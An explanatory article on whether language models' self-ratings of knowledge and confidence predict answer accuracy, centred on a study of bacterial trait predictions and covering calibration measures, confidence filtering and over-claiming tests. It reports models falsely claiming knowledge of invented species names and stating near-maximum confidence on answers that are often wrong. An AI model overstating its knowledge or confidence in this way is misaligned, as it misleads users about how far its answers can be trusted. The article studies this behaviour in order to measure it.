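# Self-rated knowledge and accuracy in language models: trend tests and filtering by confidence

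## What does it mean for self-rated knowledge to track accuracy?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text in reply to a prompt. It can answer questions, and it can also rate its own knowledge. A user who asks how much the model knows about a certain bacterium may get the reply "Extensive", and one who asks how likely the last answer is to be right may get "80%". Such ratings require only one extra prompt and no access to the model's internals, so they are an attractive way to decide which answers to keep and which to check. Testing whether they are good for that purpose requires comparing them with a set of answers that somebody has marked right or wrong.

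Psychologists have long made the same comparison in people, calling the subject metacognition, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews the research on both people and language models.

### Rating a subject and rating an answer

Strictly speaking, self-rated knowledge is a model's rating of how much it knows about a subject. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave models the name of a bacterial species and asked them to rate their knowledge of it as Limited, Moderate or Extensive, or to answer NA if they did not recognise the name. They asked for the species' traits in a separate prompt.

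Confidence applies to a single answer. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had models answer medical multiple-choice questions, then showed each model the question again with the answer it had given and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

An intermediate case is a rating of a single question before any answer exists. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, and distinguished it from P(True), the probability that a specific proposed answer is correct. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate their probability of success before and after answering factual, logical and mathematical questions. The later rating was nearly always better, though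 usually by a modest margin. The gain was largest in mathematics, perhaps because working through a long problem exposes difficulties that the question alone does not.

A model could accurately judge whether it can answer a single question but misjudge how much it knows about a whole subject. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) points out that *Is Jupiter a planet?* requires one fact, whereas knowing all the papers on a topic means retrieving many separate pieces and recognising when none are left.

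Suppose a model rates its knowledge of a species as Extensive and then answers eight of ten questions about it correctly. All ten answers carry the same rating, so the rating doesn't help find the two errors. At best, it separates species the model does well on from species it does badly on. A rating of each answer could in principle identify the two errors, so evidence that one kind of rating works is weak evidence that the other does.

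### Order, calibration and discrimination

Take 300 invented answers from one model, 100 at each of three levels of stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 50% | +20 points |
| 85% | 100 | 60 | 60% | +25 points |
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 70% | +25 points |

The relation between rating and accuracy here is monotonic, meaning that accuracy never falls as the rating rises. The 95% answers are a better choice than the 70% answers, but someone who takes "95%" at face value will expect 5 errors in the last row, where there are 30.

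That second reader needs calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. When a calibrated model assigns 75% confidence to many answers, three quarters of them are right. The model in the table is overconfident by 20 to 25 points at every level, even though its ordering is perfect.

Discrimination is how well the ratings separate individual right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. The invented model does poorly here too, since half of its least confident answers are right and nearly a third of its most confident ones are wrong. Average accuracy can rise with each level of confidence even when every level contains a mix of right and wrong answers.

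A second invented model has a different fault.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 60% | −10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | +10 points |

Suppose a model's average confidence is 60% and it is right 60% of the time at every confidence level. It is calibrated on average, but its ratings are useless for ranking answers because an answer rated 70% is no more likely to be right than one rated 50%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model that rates every answer 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings can't be used to choose which answers to check. Flat accuracy technically counts as monotonic because it never falls, so the useful test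 is whether accuracy rises with confidence, which is what trend tests look for.

According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), users misread a confidence score when it is poorly calibrated. If the score does not discriminate at all between correct and incorrect answers, it gives users no information about which answers are correct.

### Three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. For the first model:

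ECE = (100/300 × 20) + (100/300 × 25) + (100/300 × 25) = 23.3 percentage points, or 0.233.

For the second model, the same sum gives an ECE of 6.7 points. Putting all 300 of its answers into a single bin would reduce the ECE to zero, because the overconfidence in one row cancels the underconfidence in another. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width and warns that the results depend on this choice, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. This dependence on binning is a weakness of the measure, and ECE figures from two papers may not be comparable for this reason alone.

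The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.288 and the second 0.247. With the same answers and a constant confidence of 60%, a model would score 0.240, which is better than either.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first model reaches only 0.59, despite its perfect ordering, and the second gets 0.50. Both figures give half credit for ties, while the formula in Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gives none. This makes little difference with finely graded scores, but with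 only three ratings, about a third of the pairs in the first table are ties. Without credit for them, the first model's AUROC would drop to 0.43, which would make it seem worse than guessing.

So the second model does better on ECE and the Brier score, and the first does better on AUROC. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the ratings, so calibration doesn't affect it. If the first model had rated its three groups 50, 60 and 70% instead of 70, 85 and 95%, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.233, but its AUROC would still be 0.59.

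Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that this repair works whenever answers are simply right or wrong and accuracy strictly rises with the score. Under those conditions, exactly one order-preserving relabelling turns the score into a calibrated probability. They also proved that errors of order and errors of calibration can occur in almost any combination, so neither good ordering nor a low ECE is evidence of the other.

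Real models show the same separation. In the results that Steyvers and Peters plot for multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, has an AUROC of 0.778, well above chance, but is clearly overconfident. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration either. Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in ECE among the six models that Boie and colleagues tested.

### Why "Extensive" cannot be overconfident

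All three measures were easy to apply above because the invented models stated percentages. Labels such as Limited, Moderate and Extensive only give an order. In the most detailed prompt that Münch and colleagues wrote, Limited meant, among other things, fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence. This describes how well a species has been studied and doesn't imply any particular share of right answers. If 80% of the answers in the Extensive group are right, nobody can call the label overconfident or underconfident, because it doesn't specify an expected accuracy. A researcher can still test whether accuracy rises from Limited to Extensive, and can still compute an AUROC, which needs only the ranking. To compute ECE or the Brier score, someone must first assign a probability to each label.

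A prompt can define confidence phrases numerically. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models ten phrases, each with a range, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely" and 0.9 to 1.0 for "Almost certain". Because the prompt defines "Likely", a model that gets 80% of its "Likely" answers right is underconfident.

Researchers can also convert the labels to numbers afterwards. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an earlier scale that turns "High" into 0.7 and "Very high" into 1.0. On that scale, a single wrong answer rated "Very high" counts as miscalibration, and it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the model and how much from the conversion.

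There does not seem to be a natural way to convert verbal ratings into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability. The models kept the expressions in the same order as people do, but they put "possible" at about 51 on average, where people put it at about 37, and they disagreed with one another most about that word. The order of verbal ratings seems to be more reliable than the numbers assigned to them.

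A third way is to measure each group's accuracy on marked answers and use that as the number for its label. "Extensive" then means 80% because 80% of the marked answers with that label were right. This guarantees that the labels are calibrated on the marked answers, so only new answers can test the calibration.

### Counting right answers

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the rest. Suppose that 10 of 100 species form spores. A model that answers "no" for every species is 90% accurate but identifies none of the spore-formers.

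Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing the share of right answers within each true class and then averaging over the classes. The model that always replies "no" gets 0% of the spore-formers and 100% of the others right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model that gets 8 of the 10 spore-formers and 72 of the 90 others right scores 80% on both measures, which puts its plain accuracy ten points below that of the model that always replies "no". With three classes, such as three levels of biosafety, a model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 33%. Because each of the ten spore-formers now counts for five percentage points, a few species in the rare class can change the result considerably.

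Filtering by confidence means keeping only the answers whose rating reaches a chosen level. Coverage is the share of all items kept, and filtered accuracy is the accuracy of the kept answers. When every error counts equally, *selective risk* is the share of errors among the kept answers, or one minus filtered accuracy. The term appears in papers such as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026).

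*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) works through an example in which 62 of 100 answers were right. The confidence scores were not self-ratings. They came from a small statistical model that used signals such as the agreement among repeated answers, but the arithmetic is the same. Of the 50 answers with the highest scores, 47 were right, so keeping only those gives 50% coverage and 94% filtered accuracy. Of the other 50, 15 were right, an accuracy of 30%. For anyone who needs all 100 answers, accuracy is still 62%.

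Accuracy can rise with the rating even when the rating can't be trusted. It does so in the first invented table, where 30 of the 100 answers at 95% confidence are wrong. Münch and colleagues come close to inferring trustworthiness from the trend when they call self-rated knowledge a reliable indicator of accuracy after finding that accuracy mostly rose with it. Similarly, a model can be inaccurate overall even if the answers kept after filtering are accurate. Keeping only the 95% answers in that table raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, at a coverage of one third, without changing any of the model's answers.

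## What happened when models rated their knowledge of 3,884 bacterial species?

Specialists fill databases of bacterial traits by hand from research papers and laboratory records, and many gaps remain. Münch and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could fill some of them, and whether a model's rating of its own knowledge could help decide which answers to accept. Most of their tests used 3,884 species with fairly complete trait labels, drawn from an existing collection, Bugphyzz. A second set of 15,256 species had sparser labels.

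The models were told only the name of each species. They could not search the web or consult a database, and the trait prompt contained no solved examples. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, to zero after finding in trial runs that other settings hardly affected accuracy.

The models came out between 2023 and 2025 and ranged from small ones that run on a local computer to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The largest experiment included 57 models, and the other experiments used fewer because of cost. Twenty-two models rated their knowledge of the real species, and the main comparison of trait accuracy covers 31.

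### One prompt for the rating, another for the traits

The study's website, MicrobeLLM, shows the exact prompts. The rating prompt defines Extensive as more than 50 scientific articles, more than 10 strains and several complete genome sequences, and gives *Escherichia coli* as an example. Moderate means 10 to 50 articles and 5 to 10 strains, and Limited means less than that. The researchers also tested the NA option with 200 invented names.

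The trait prompt asks for 13 traits in a single reply. Münch and colleagues scored ten of these:

- Gram staining, a dye test that sorts bacteria by their cell walls
- motility, the ability to move
- cell shape
- spore formation
- biofilm formation, the ability to grow in a layer attached to a surface
- tolerance of extreme environments
- association with a host
- the ability to cause disease in animals
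- the ability to cause disease in plants
- biosafety level, the degree of laboratory containment a species requires

They left out the other three, including oxygen requirements, because a species can have several values at once or because too few species had labels.

This second prompt is forced-choice. The model must answer TRUE or FALSE for motility and choose one of three levels for biosafety. "I don't know" is not an option, so a model can't raise its score by skipping hard species. It must also answer for species it has just rated NA or Limited, so accuracy can be compared across the ratings.

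The researchers then matched each trait answer with that model's rating of the species. Suppose a model rates 120 labelled species as Moderate, of which 80 are motile (able to move) and 40 are not. If it correctly classifies 72 of the motile species and 26 of the non-motile ones, its balanced accuracy for motility in the Moderate group is the average of 90% and 65%, or 77.5%. The trend is based on the same calculation for every model, trait and rating, excluding species rated NA.

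Münch, Safaei and colleagues use balanced accuracy because the classes are uneven, and most species in the data do not cause disease. They explain this in *Evaluating LLM performance on fundamental microbial phenotype prediction*, a page on the same website.

One weakness of the design is that a single rating covers all ten traits, even though researchers may have written hundreds of articles about the disease a species causes and none about whether it forms biofilms. A reviewer seems to have raised this point, because MicrobeLLM also includes prompts for rating each trait separately, which were written for the reply to reviewers. They were meant to check whether the rating of a species approximates the combined ratings of its traits. The article's main text gives no results from them.

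### The groups differed from model to model

All 22 models gave the same rating to only 91 species, such as *Escherichia coli* (Extensive) and the recently described *Chryseobacterium ginsengisoli* (Limited). They used two different ratings for 1,046 species, three for 2,291, and all four possible ratings for the remaining 456. Münch and colleagues trace many of the worst disagreements to the species' names, for instance when taxonomists had recently moved a species to another genus.

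The models also differed in how often they used the top rating, "Extensive". GPT-4 gave it to 111 species, about 3% of the total, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave it to 1,391, or 36%. An average over all "Extensive" groups therefore combines a short list of famous species from GPT-4 with more than a third of the dataset from GPT-4o-mini.

Before any split by rating, accuracy depended heavily on the trait. Balanced accuracy, averaged over the models, was 89.8% for spore formation but 53.0% for biofilm formation; guessing would give 50%. The best models averaged about 77% over all traits.

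### Two versions of the minimum group size

Accuracy is unstable in groups with very few species, so the researchers set minimum sizes, but they describe these minimums in two ways. According to the results section, they included a model's figures for a trait only if each knowledge group had at least 30 labelled species, and each group also needed at least 250 observations across all models. The methods section instead lists minimums of "at least 30 paired observations per phenotype" (observable trait) and 250 samples per knowledge group, without stating whether the 250 is a total across all models.

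The difference matters most for models that rarely use one of the ratings. For example, a model might have 500 labelled species for plant disease and rate 12 of them as Extensive. The wording in the results would exclude this model from the analysis of that trait. A literal reading of the methods would keep it, because it has far more than 30 observations for the trait, but its Extensive figure would depend on 12 species. The researchers probably applied the stricter version, since they call it "stringent" and describe it in more detail. They have published their code and the full database of model answers, so others can recompute the group figures both ways.

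### Accuracy rose by about seven points

Average balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, rose with the models' self-rated knowledge, from 72.6% for species rated Limited to 76.2% for Moderate and 79.7% for Extensive. The two increases were nearly equal.

Münch and colleagues tested the rise with the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, a trend test for ordered groups, and got z = 5.02 and p = 2.54 × 10⁻⁷. If the ratings had no relation to accuracy and the test's assumptions held, a rise at least this consistent would occur by chance about once in four million tries. The p-value is consistent with a one-sided test, which checks only for a rise. The researchers do not specify in the main text what counted as one observation. It was presumably the balanced accuracy of one model on one trait within one group, because a single answer has no balanced accuracy.

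The evidence that accuracy rises with self-rated knowledge is strong, but the rise is modest compared with other differences in the same data. The gap between the easiest and hardest traits is almost 37 points, five times the gap between Limited and Extensive. Mid-sized models from 2023 scored roughly 10 points below the best models of 2024 and 2025. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer would learn more from the trait it concerns than from the model's rating of the species.

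The researchers also tested each trait separately. Running many tests makes false positives more likely. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37%. To correct for this, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that depends on its rank. With nine tests, the limit is 0.05/9 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 0.05/9 for the second smallest, and 0.05 for the largest. The procedure finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. On average, no more than 5% of the significant results should then be false positives. An adjusted p-value includes this correction, so it can be compared directly with 0.05.

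After the correction, the trend was clearest for plant disease (adjusted p = 1.53 × 10⁻⁷) and Gram staining (3.18 × 10⁻⁵). It remained significant for every other trait except tolerance of extreme environments. In a separate calculation, the researchers coded the ratings as 1, 2 and 3 and correlated them with accuracy. Nine of the ten traits had enough data, and eight of those had a positive correlation. The average correlation across traits was 0.75.

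The failure on extreme environments may be partly due to the wording of the question. The trait prompt offers TRUE and FALSE but never defines an extreme environment, so a model could have plenty of information about a species and still apply a different definition from the database's. Münch and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. They attribute departures from the trend in individual model-trait combinations to the smaller number of species in the higher groups.

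### Keeping only the Extensive species

The next step was filtering. The researchers compared balanced accuracy on all species with balanced accuracy on the species that the model had rated Extensive. They give these changes in the text:

| Trait | All species | Extensive only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram staining | 69.5% | 98.1% | +28.7 |
| Plant disease | 79.4% | 90.9% | +11.5 |
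| Biosafety level | – | – | +4.28 |
| Host association | – | – | +3.15 |
| Motility | – | – | −0.49 |
| Extreme environments | – | – | −7.04 |

(A dash marks a figure that appears only as a change. The Gram-staining change differs by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

The caption of the matching figure reads "substantial improvements for eight of nine phenotypes". This contradicts the text, where two traits declined. With nine traits in the figure, at most seven could have improved, or eight if all ten are counted. The phrase may come from the correlation results, where eight of nine were positive.

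The gain on Gram staining is far larger than any other, and its cause is uncertain. Species that stain inconsistently, called Gram-variable, had caused most of the problems on this trait, so the result depends on how many of them remained after filtering. It is also unclear which models the two percentages describe. In the results section, Münch and colleagues attribute the 28.7-point gain to restricting the species. In the discussion, they again use Gram staining as the example but credit an improvement of "up to 28 percentage points" to choosing the best model for each trait. If both passages refer to the same comparison, some of the gain could come from switching models.

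The biosafety gain is fragile because only eight species in the data belong to level 3, and that class makes up a third of the balanced accuracy. When all eight are present, one more correct answer would raise balanced accuracy by 4.2 points, about as much as the reported gain of 4.28.

Filtering did not improve accuracy for motility, although the trend across the three groups was apparently significant. Both results can be true because the trend test pools many models, whereas the filter figures may come from one model per trait. The filter also compares the Extensive species with all species, including the Extensive ones, so the contrast is smaller than between Extensive and Limited.

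The text does not report how many species the filter removed for each trait, so the 98.1% on Gram staining could apply to a third of the species or to a few dozen.

### New labels for species that had none

Münch and colleagues then used the filter as intended, to propose labels where the databases had none. For each trait, they took the best model's answers in the set of 3,884 species and kept only those for species where it had rated its knowledge Extensive. This produced 295 new assignments for 256 species and raised the completeness of the labels by 0.76 percentage points. Of the new assignments, 109 were for cell shape.

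For the larger set of 15,256 species they used one model, xAI's grok-3-mini, which had performed well on the first set at a reasonable cost. They kept an answer if the model had rated the species Extensive and the database had no label for that trait. The result was another 1,382 assignments, covering 253 species. That is 1.7% of the species in the set, with between five and six new labels for each. (In the discussion they give 1,382 as the yield of both exercises together, but by the counts in the results the total would be 1,677.)

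A third of the 1,382 assignments concern two traits for which the evidence is weak. Of these, 236 are for motility, where filtering did not improve accuracy, and 228 are for biofilm formation, where the average model did barely better than chance. A strong model such as grok-3-mini may well beat that average, but a rating of Extensive for a species is little reassurance that the model is right about its biofilms.

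The researchers checked a sample of 45 new assignments, stratified to cover different kinds, for support in the scientific literature. They describe this as manual verification, but they used "an agentic LLM system", which is a language model that carries out a task over several steps. It had access to web search and to bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints. In the main text, the researchers do not name the system or report how many of its verdicts a person reviewed.

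Among the assignments rated Extensive, 26 had a clear result, and the literature supported 21 of these (81%). Münch and colleagues note that this matches the same models' average balanced accuracy of 82% on species with labels. They take this as a sign that the new assignments are labels missing from the databases and not hallucinations (plausible but invented statements).

The closeness of the 81% and 82% figures is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they agree. With 26 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 62% to 91%. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the 81% is a plain proportion and the 82% is a balanced accuracy. The calculation omits cases without a clear result, which probably involve the traits that are hardest to find in print. A language model that searches the literature has better evidence than one answering from memory,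 but it can misread a paper and may share some of the first model's mistaken assumptions about a genus.

If the spot check's error rate holds for all 1,382 new assignments, roughly 265 of them are wrong. The errors it found were mostly in morphological traits, especially cell shape, where models tended to apply what is typical of a genus to every species in it. Cell shape also had the most new labels in the first set.

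### What the researchers concluded

Münch and colleagues conclude that the ratings give users a systematic way to separate reliable from unreliable information. Münch, Safaei and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion in a November 2025 preprint, *Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models for Microbial Phenotype Annotation*. Both abstracts describe self-reported confidence as "effectively distinguishing between high- and low-confidence inferences", which any confidence rating does by definition. Whether it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones needs testing, and the evidence that it does is an average rise of seven points from filtering, with large gains on two traits and small or negative changes on several others.

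Their advice is more cautious than the abstract. They recommend choosing a model separately for each trait and having an expert review individual assignments before anyone adds them to a database, especially for traits like cell shape. They acknowledge that the new labels in the larger set may be less certain than those in the first, and that the reliability of new assignments varies by trait. They see the filter as a way to decide which answers an expert should review first.

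They also list limits that no filter would remove. A model does not show which source an answer came from, and nobody outside the company that trained it can check whether the relevant papers were in its training data. Recently renamed species are easy to confuse, and so little has been written about newly described ones that asking a model about them by name alone is unreliable. The study covered only general-purpose models without access to search, so specialised models, or ones that look up papers before answering, might do better.

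The accuracy figures will soon be out of date, as the researchers say. Larger models were more accurate (a correlation of 0.74 between size and accuracy, over 15 models), and newer ones were somewhat more accurate too (0.43, over 29 models). Stronger models have come out since, and they will probably make fewer errors on these traits. Their errors may no longer be more common among the species they rate Limited, since a model that improved most on obscure species would have a smaller difference in error rate between those species and the rest.

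## Does a self-rating measure the model's own knowledge?

A model that rates its knowledge of *Escherichia coli* as Extensive may be able to recall a great deal about the species. It may instead have learned only that *E. coli* is famous, which reveals little about how much of the research it can reproduce. Or it may be following the prompt, since Münch and colleagues' prompt gives *E. coli* as its example of an Extensive species. A rating can reflect recall, fame and the prompt's wording together, and the rise in accuracy from Limited to Extensive doesn't show how much each contributes.

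Whether self-ratings reflect a model's recall or a topic's fame matters to anyone who uses them to choose answers. Ratings that reflect recall should differ between two models that know different things, while ratings that reflect fame should be much the same for every model, and a search engine could supply them more easily.

### Two hundred species that do not exist

A model's claim to know a real species well is hard to refute because most training data are secret. But if the species is invented, any claim to know it is false.

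Psychologists have long tested people this way with over-claiming questionnaires, which ask how familiar someone is with a list of names, books or technical terms, some of them made up. If two people each claim to know 80% of the real items, those answers alone don't distinguish them. But if one claims to know 10% of the invented items and the other claims 70%, the first probably does know many of the real ones, while the second is mostly showing a readiness to say yes.

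Münch and colleagues made up 200 species names, 50 of each of four kinds:

- two English words, such as "Amber Field"
- two Latin-looking words, such as *Solispira lumina*
- a real genus with an invented second name, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*
- an invented genus with a real second name, such as *Temporibacter coli*

Fifty-seven models were asked to rate their knowledge of each name, with NA as the correct reply. Of 11,399 replies, 66% were NA, 33.6% claimed some knowledge, and the rest were failures. The best model, GPT-5-nano, falsely claimed some knowledge of 0.5% of the names, and the worst, Llama 3.2 3B, did so for 92%.

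These rates count a rating of Limited as a false claim, which is strict for a name like *Mycobacterium ferrum*, because a model may know a lot about the genus. Münch, Safaei and colleagues also give the range when only Moderate and Extensive count as false claims, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a page on their website. It runs from almost zero for the leading models to about 65% for the weakest, so the weakest models' false claims were not just cautious ratings of Limited.

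A low rate of false claims can also come from general caution. GPT-5-nano, the best model on the invented names, answered NA for about twice as many real species as other models. It may not have known some of those species, or it may have been quick to answer NA. This is why the over-claiming method needs the rates for both real and invented names. The test also only checks whether a model can tell knowing nothing from knowing something. A model could reject every invented name and still be unable to tell a species it knows moderately well from one it knows extensively.

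### The same model with a different prompt

Münch and colleagues compared 57 models using the longest of three prompts, and also tried the two shorter ones on a few models. The self-ratings of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, indicated knowledge of 98% of the invented species with the shortest prompt, 97.5% with the middle one and 74% with the longest.

According to the website, the shortest prompt did not offer NA, so a model that followed it had to make a false claim. Offering NA in the middle prompt reduced false claims only from 196 to 195 out of 200. The improvement came with the longest prompt, which also defines each level by numbers of articles, strains and genomes. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku made false claims for at most 1.5% of the names with any of the prompts. With the shortest prompt, they presumably avoided false claims by refusing the three labels,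 which were the only options.

Numerical ratings depend on the prompt too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares requests for a "probability" with requests for a "confidence", on scales such as 0 to 1 and 0 to 10. Larger models gave more consistent ratings across wordings.

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) varied only the confidence scale. It gave six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68.4% of the questions and got 79% of those right. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95, and was right on 85% of those questions.

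They then changed the scale and measured how much information the ratings carried about correctness. Their measure, metacognitive efficiency, is meant to be 1 when the ratings carry all the available information and 0 when they carry none. Efficiency was higher on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100 for every model, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. It was much lower on a scale from 60 to 100 (0.69 for GPT-5.2), because the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, more than a fifth of one small model's ratings fell outside the permitted range.

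The absolute values are hard to interpret because Dai and Wang's formula calculates both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio from the confidence ratings, whereas studies of people calculate one of them from the answers themselves. Comparing the scales is more informative. Accuracy stayed about the same across scales, so the differences came from how the models turned any knowledge they had into a number. Ratings on the coarsest scale, 0 to 5, separated right from wrong answers worst for every model. A choice of three labels, as in the bacterial study, may lose information in the same way, although written definitions could make up for some of the loss.

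A self-rating is least useful when the model gives every answer the top rating. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. The AUROC was 0.554, barely above chance, and a filter that kept only high-confidence answers would have removed very few.

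### Fame

Münch and colleagues tested whether the ratings reflected how much information was available by comparing them with the number of Google results for each species' exact name. The counts ranged from 118 million for *E. coli* to four for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.704 for GPT-4 and 0.362 for GPT-4o-mini.

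Münch and colleagues attribute much of this difference to GPT-4o-mini using the top label far more often. A label shared by 1,391 species can't reflect the large differences in fame among them. The two correlations also cover different species, because each excludes the species that its model rated NA, and GPT-4 used NA about twice as often as most other models.

On their website, Münch and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of good calibration and class an Extensive rating for a species with few search results as "poor alignment". But a model could get a high correlation by judging only how famous each species is. An accurate report of the model's knowledge would also follow fame, because models learn more about species that people write more about, so a high correlation doesn't show which of the two the ratings reflect.

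The longest prompt, which includes counts of articles, strains and genomes, makes the problem worse. Taken literally, it calls for a rating of how much research exists on a species, so a model that followed it perfectly would rate the literature rather than its own knowledge. The correct rating would then be the same for every model.

Search counts are also an imperfect measure of how familiar a model is with a subject. In *Have (A)I Seen this Before?*, Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues (2026) had models assess their knowledge of 15 topics and compared the results with experts' ratings and with counts from Bing, Google and Wikipedia. The self-assessments matched the experts' ratings fairly well, especially when the models ranked the topics instead of scoring each from 1 to 5. They matched the search counts less closely and less consistently. Fifteen topics are too few for precise figures,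 but the results suggest that a low correlation with Google results, like GPT-4o-mini's, does not prove that a model's self-ratings are poor.

### Do models report what they know or what is well known?

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, compared self-reports with both general fame and a model's own record. Their NameRank score measures how widely language models recognise a person, tool or other named thing. They ask 36 models to describe the named thing, and another model judges whether each description contains a specific correct fact that the question did not give away. The score is the share of the 36 models whose descriptions contain such a fact.

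Li and Shi collected the self-reports by showing 3,350 pairs of names to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asking each model which of the two it knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither. Li and Shi then used each model's choices to rank the names, much as chess ratings use the results of games to rank players.

| Ranking by self-report compared with | Correlation |
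|---|---|
| NameRank, three models combined | about 0.83 |
| NameRank, each model separately | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| The other vendors' rankings by self-report | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| The model's own record on names it knew | −0.09 to 0.04 |

Li and Shi conclude that the models' self-ratings reflect a shared impression of how famous a name is, learned from similar training text. The bottom row is the most striking evidence for this but the least reliable. A model's "own record" is a score for a single description, based on how much of a reference text it covered and how accurately. A model could know a person well and still score badly if its description left out many of the details in the reference text. Li and Shi warn that these scores are not a scale of how deeply a model knows different things. The agreement between vendors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar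 text will know similar things, so accurate self-reports would agree too.

Some of Li and Shi's other results suggest that the models do have information about themselves. When a model's own record showed that it knew only one name in a pair, it chose that name 63 to 74% of the time and the unknown one 9 to 14% of the time. The known name was probably also the more famous one in most of these pairs, so Li and Shi picked out the pairs where the unknown name was more famous. A model that relied only on fame would choose the unknown name, but the three models did so in at most 9% of these pairs. They mostly chose the name they knew or declined to choose.

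That is fairly direct evidence against the view that only fame matters, but it comes from only 109 pairs across the three models. The test is also somewhat circular, because a name counted as unknown if the model had replied "unknown" when asked to describe it. If the model later doesn't choose that name, this may only show that its self-reports are consistent.

In 684 pairs of an invented name and one the model knew, these models preferred the invented name only once. Together, the results suggest that recent leading models can tell names they recognise from names they don't. There is much less evidence that they can tell how much they know about the names they recognise, and the step from Limited to Extensive depends on that ability.

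Relying on fame does the most harm when the famous answer is wrong. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six older models to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. The models' wrong answers were often people or places better known than the correct answer. Wrong answers also tended to get higher confidence if they were popular or if Wikipedia often mentioned them together with the subject of the question, although this varied between datasets. The study measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, so the result may not apply to self-ratings that a model states.

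*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar failure on multiple-choice questions. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or popular, but accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for popular ones. That 3% is far below chance, which suggests that the popular options were mostly decoys. In ordinary questions, where famous answers are often right, favoring popular options would cause fewer errors and be harder to notice.

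### Signals that the ratings leave out

A model's stated rating is one source of information about whether its answer is right. Another is its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing a question. Researchers can train a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer will be correct.

Cacioli did this with Gemma 3 4B, the model that nearly always gave the maximum confidence rating. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.554 for the stated ratings. Even the spread of probabilities over the first word of the answer did better than the ratings, at 0.701. The model therefore contained a good deal of information about its own errors that its ratings did not reflect.

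Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in three small open models. In one of them, a probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over repeated attempts. A separate probe predicted the model's stated confidence, but from an almost unrelated pattern in the hidden states. When the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the patterns for confidence and accuracy pointed in opposite directions. If this holds for larger models, it is a reason to ask for ratings in a separate prompt, as Münch and colleagues did.

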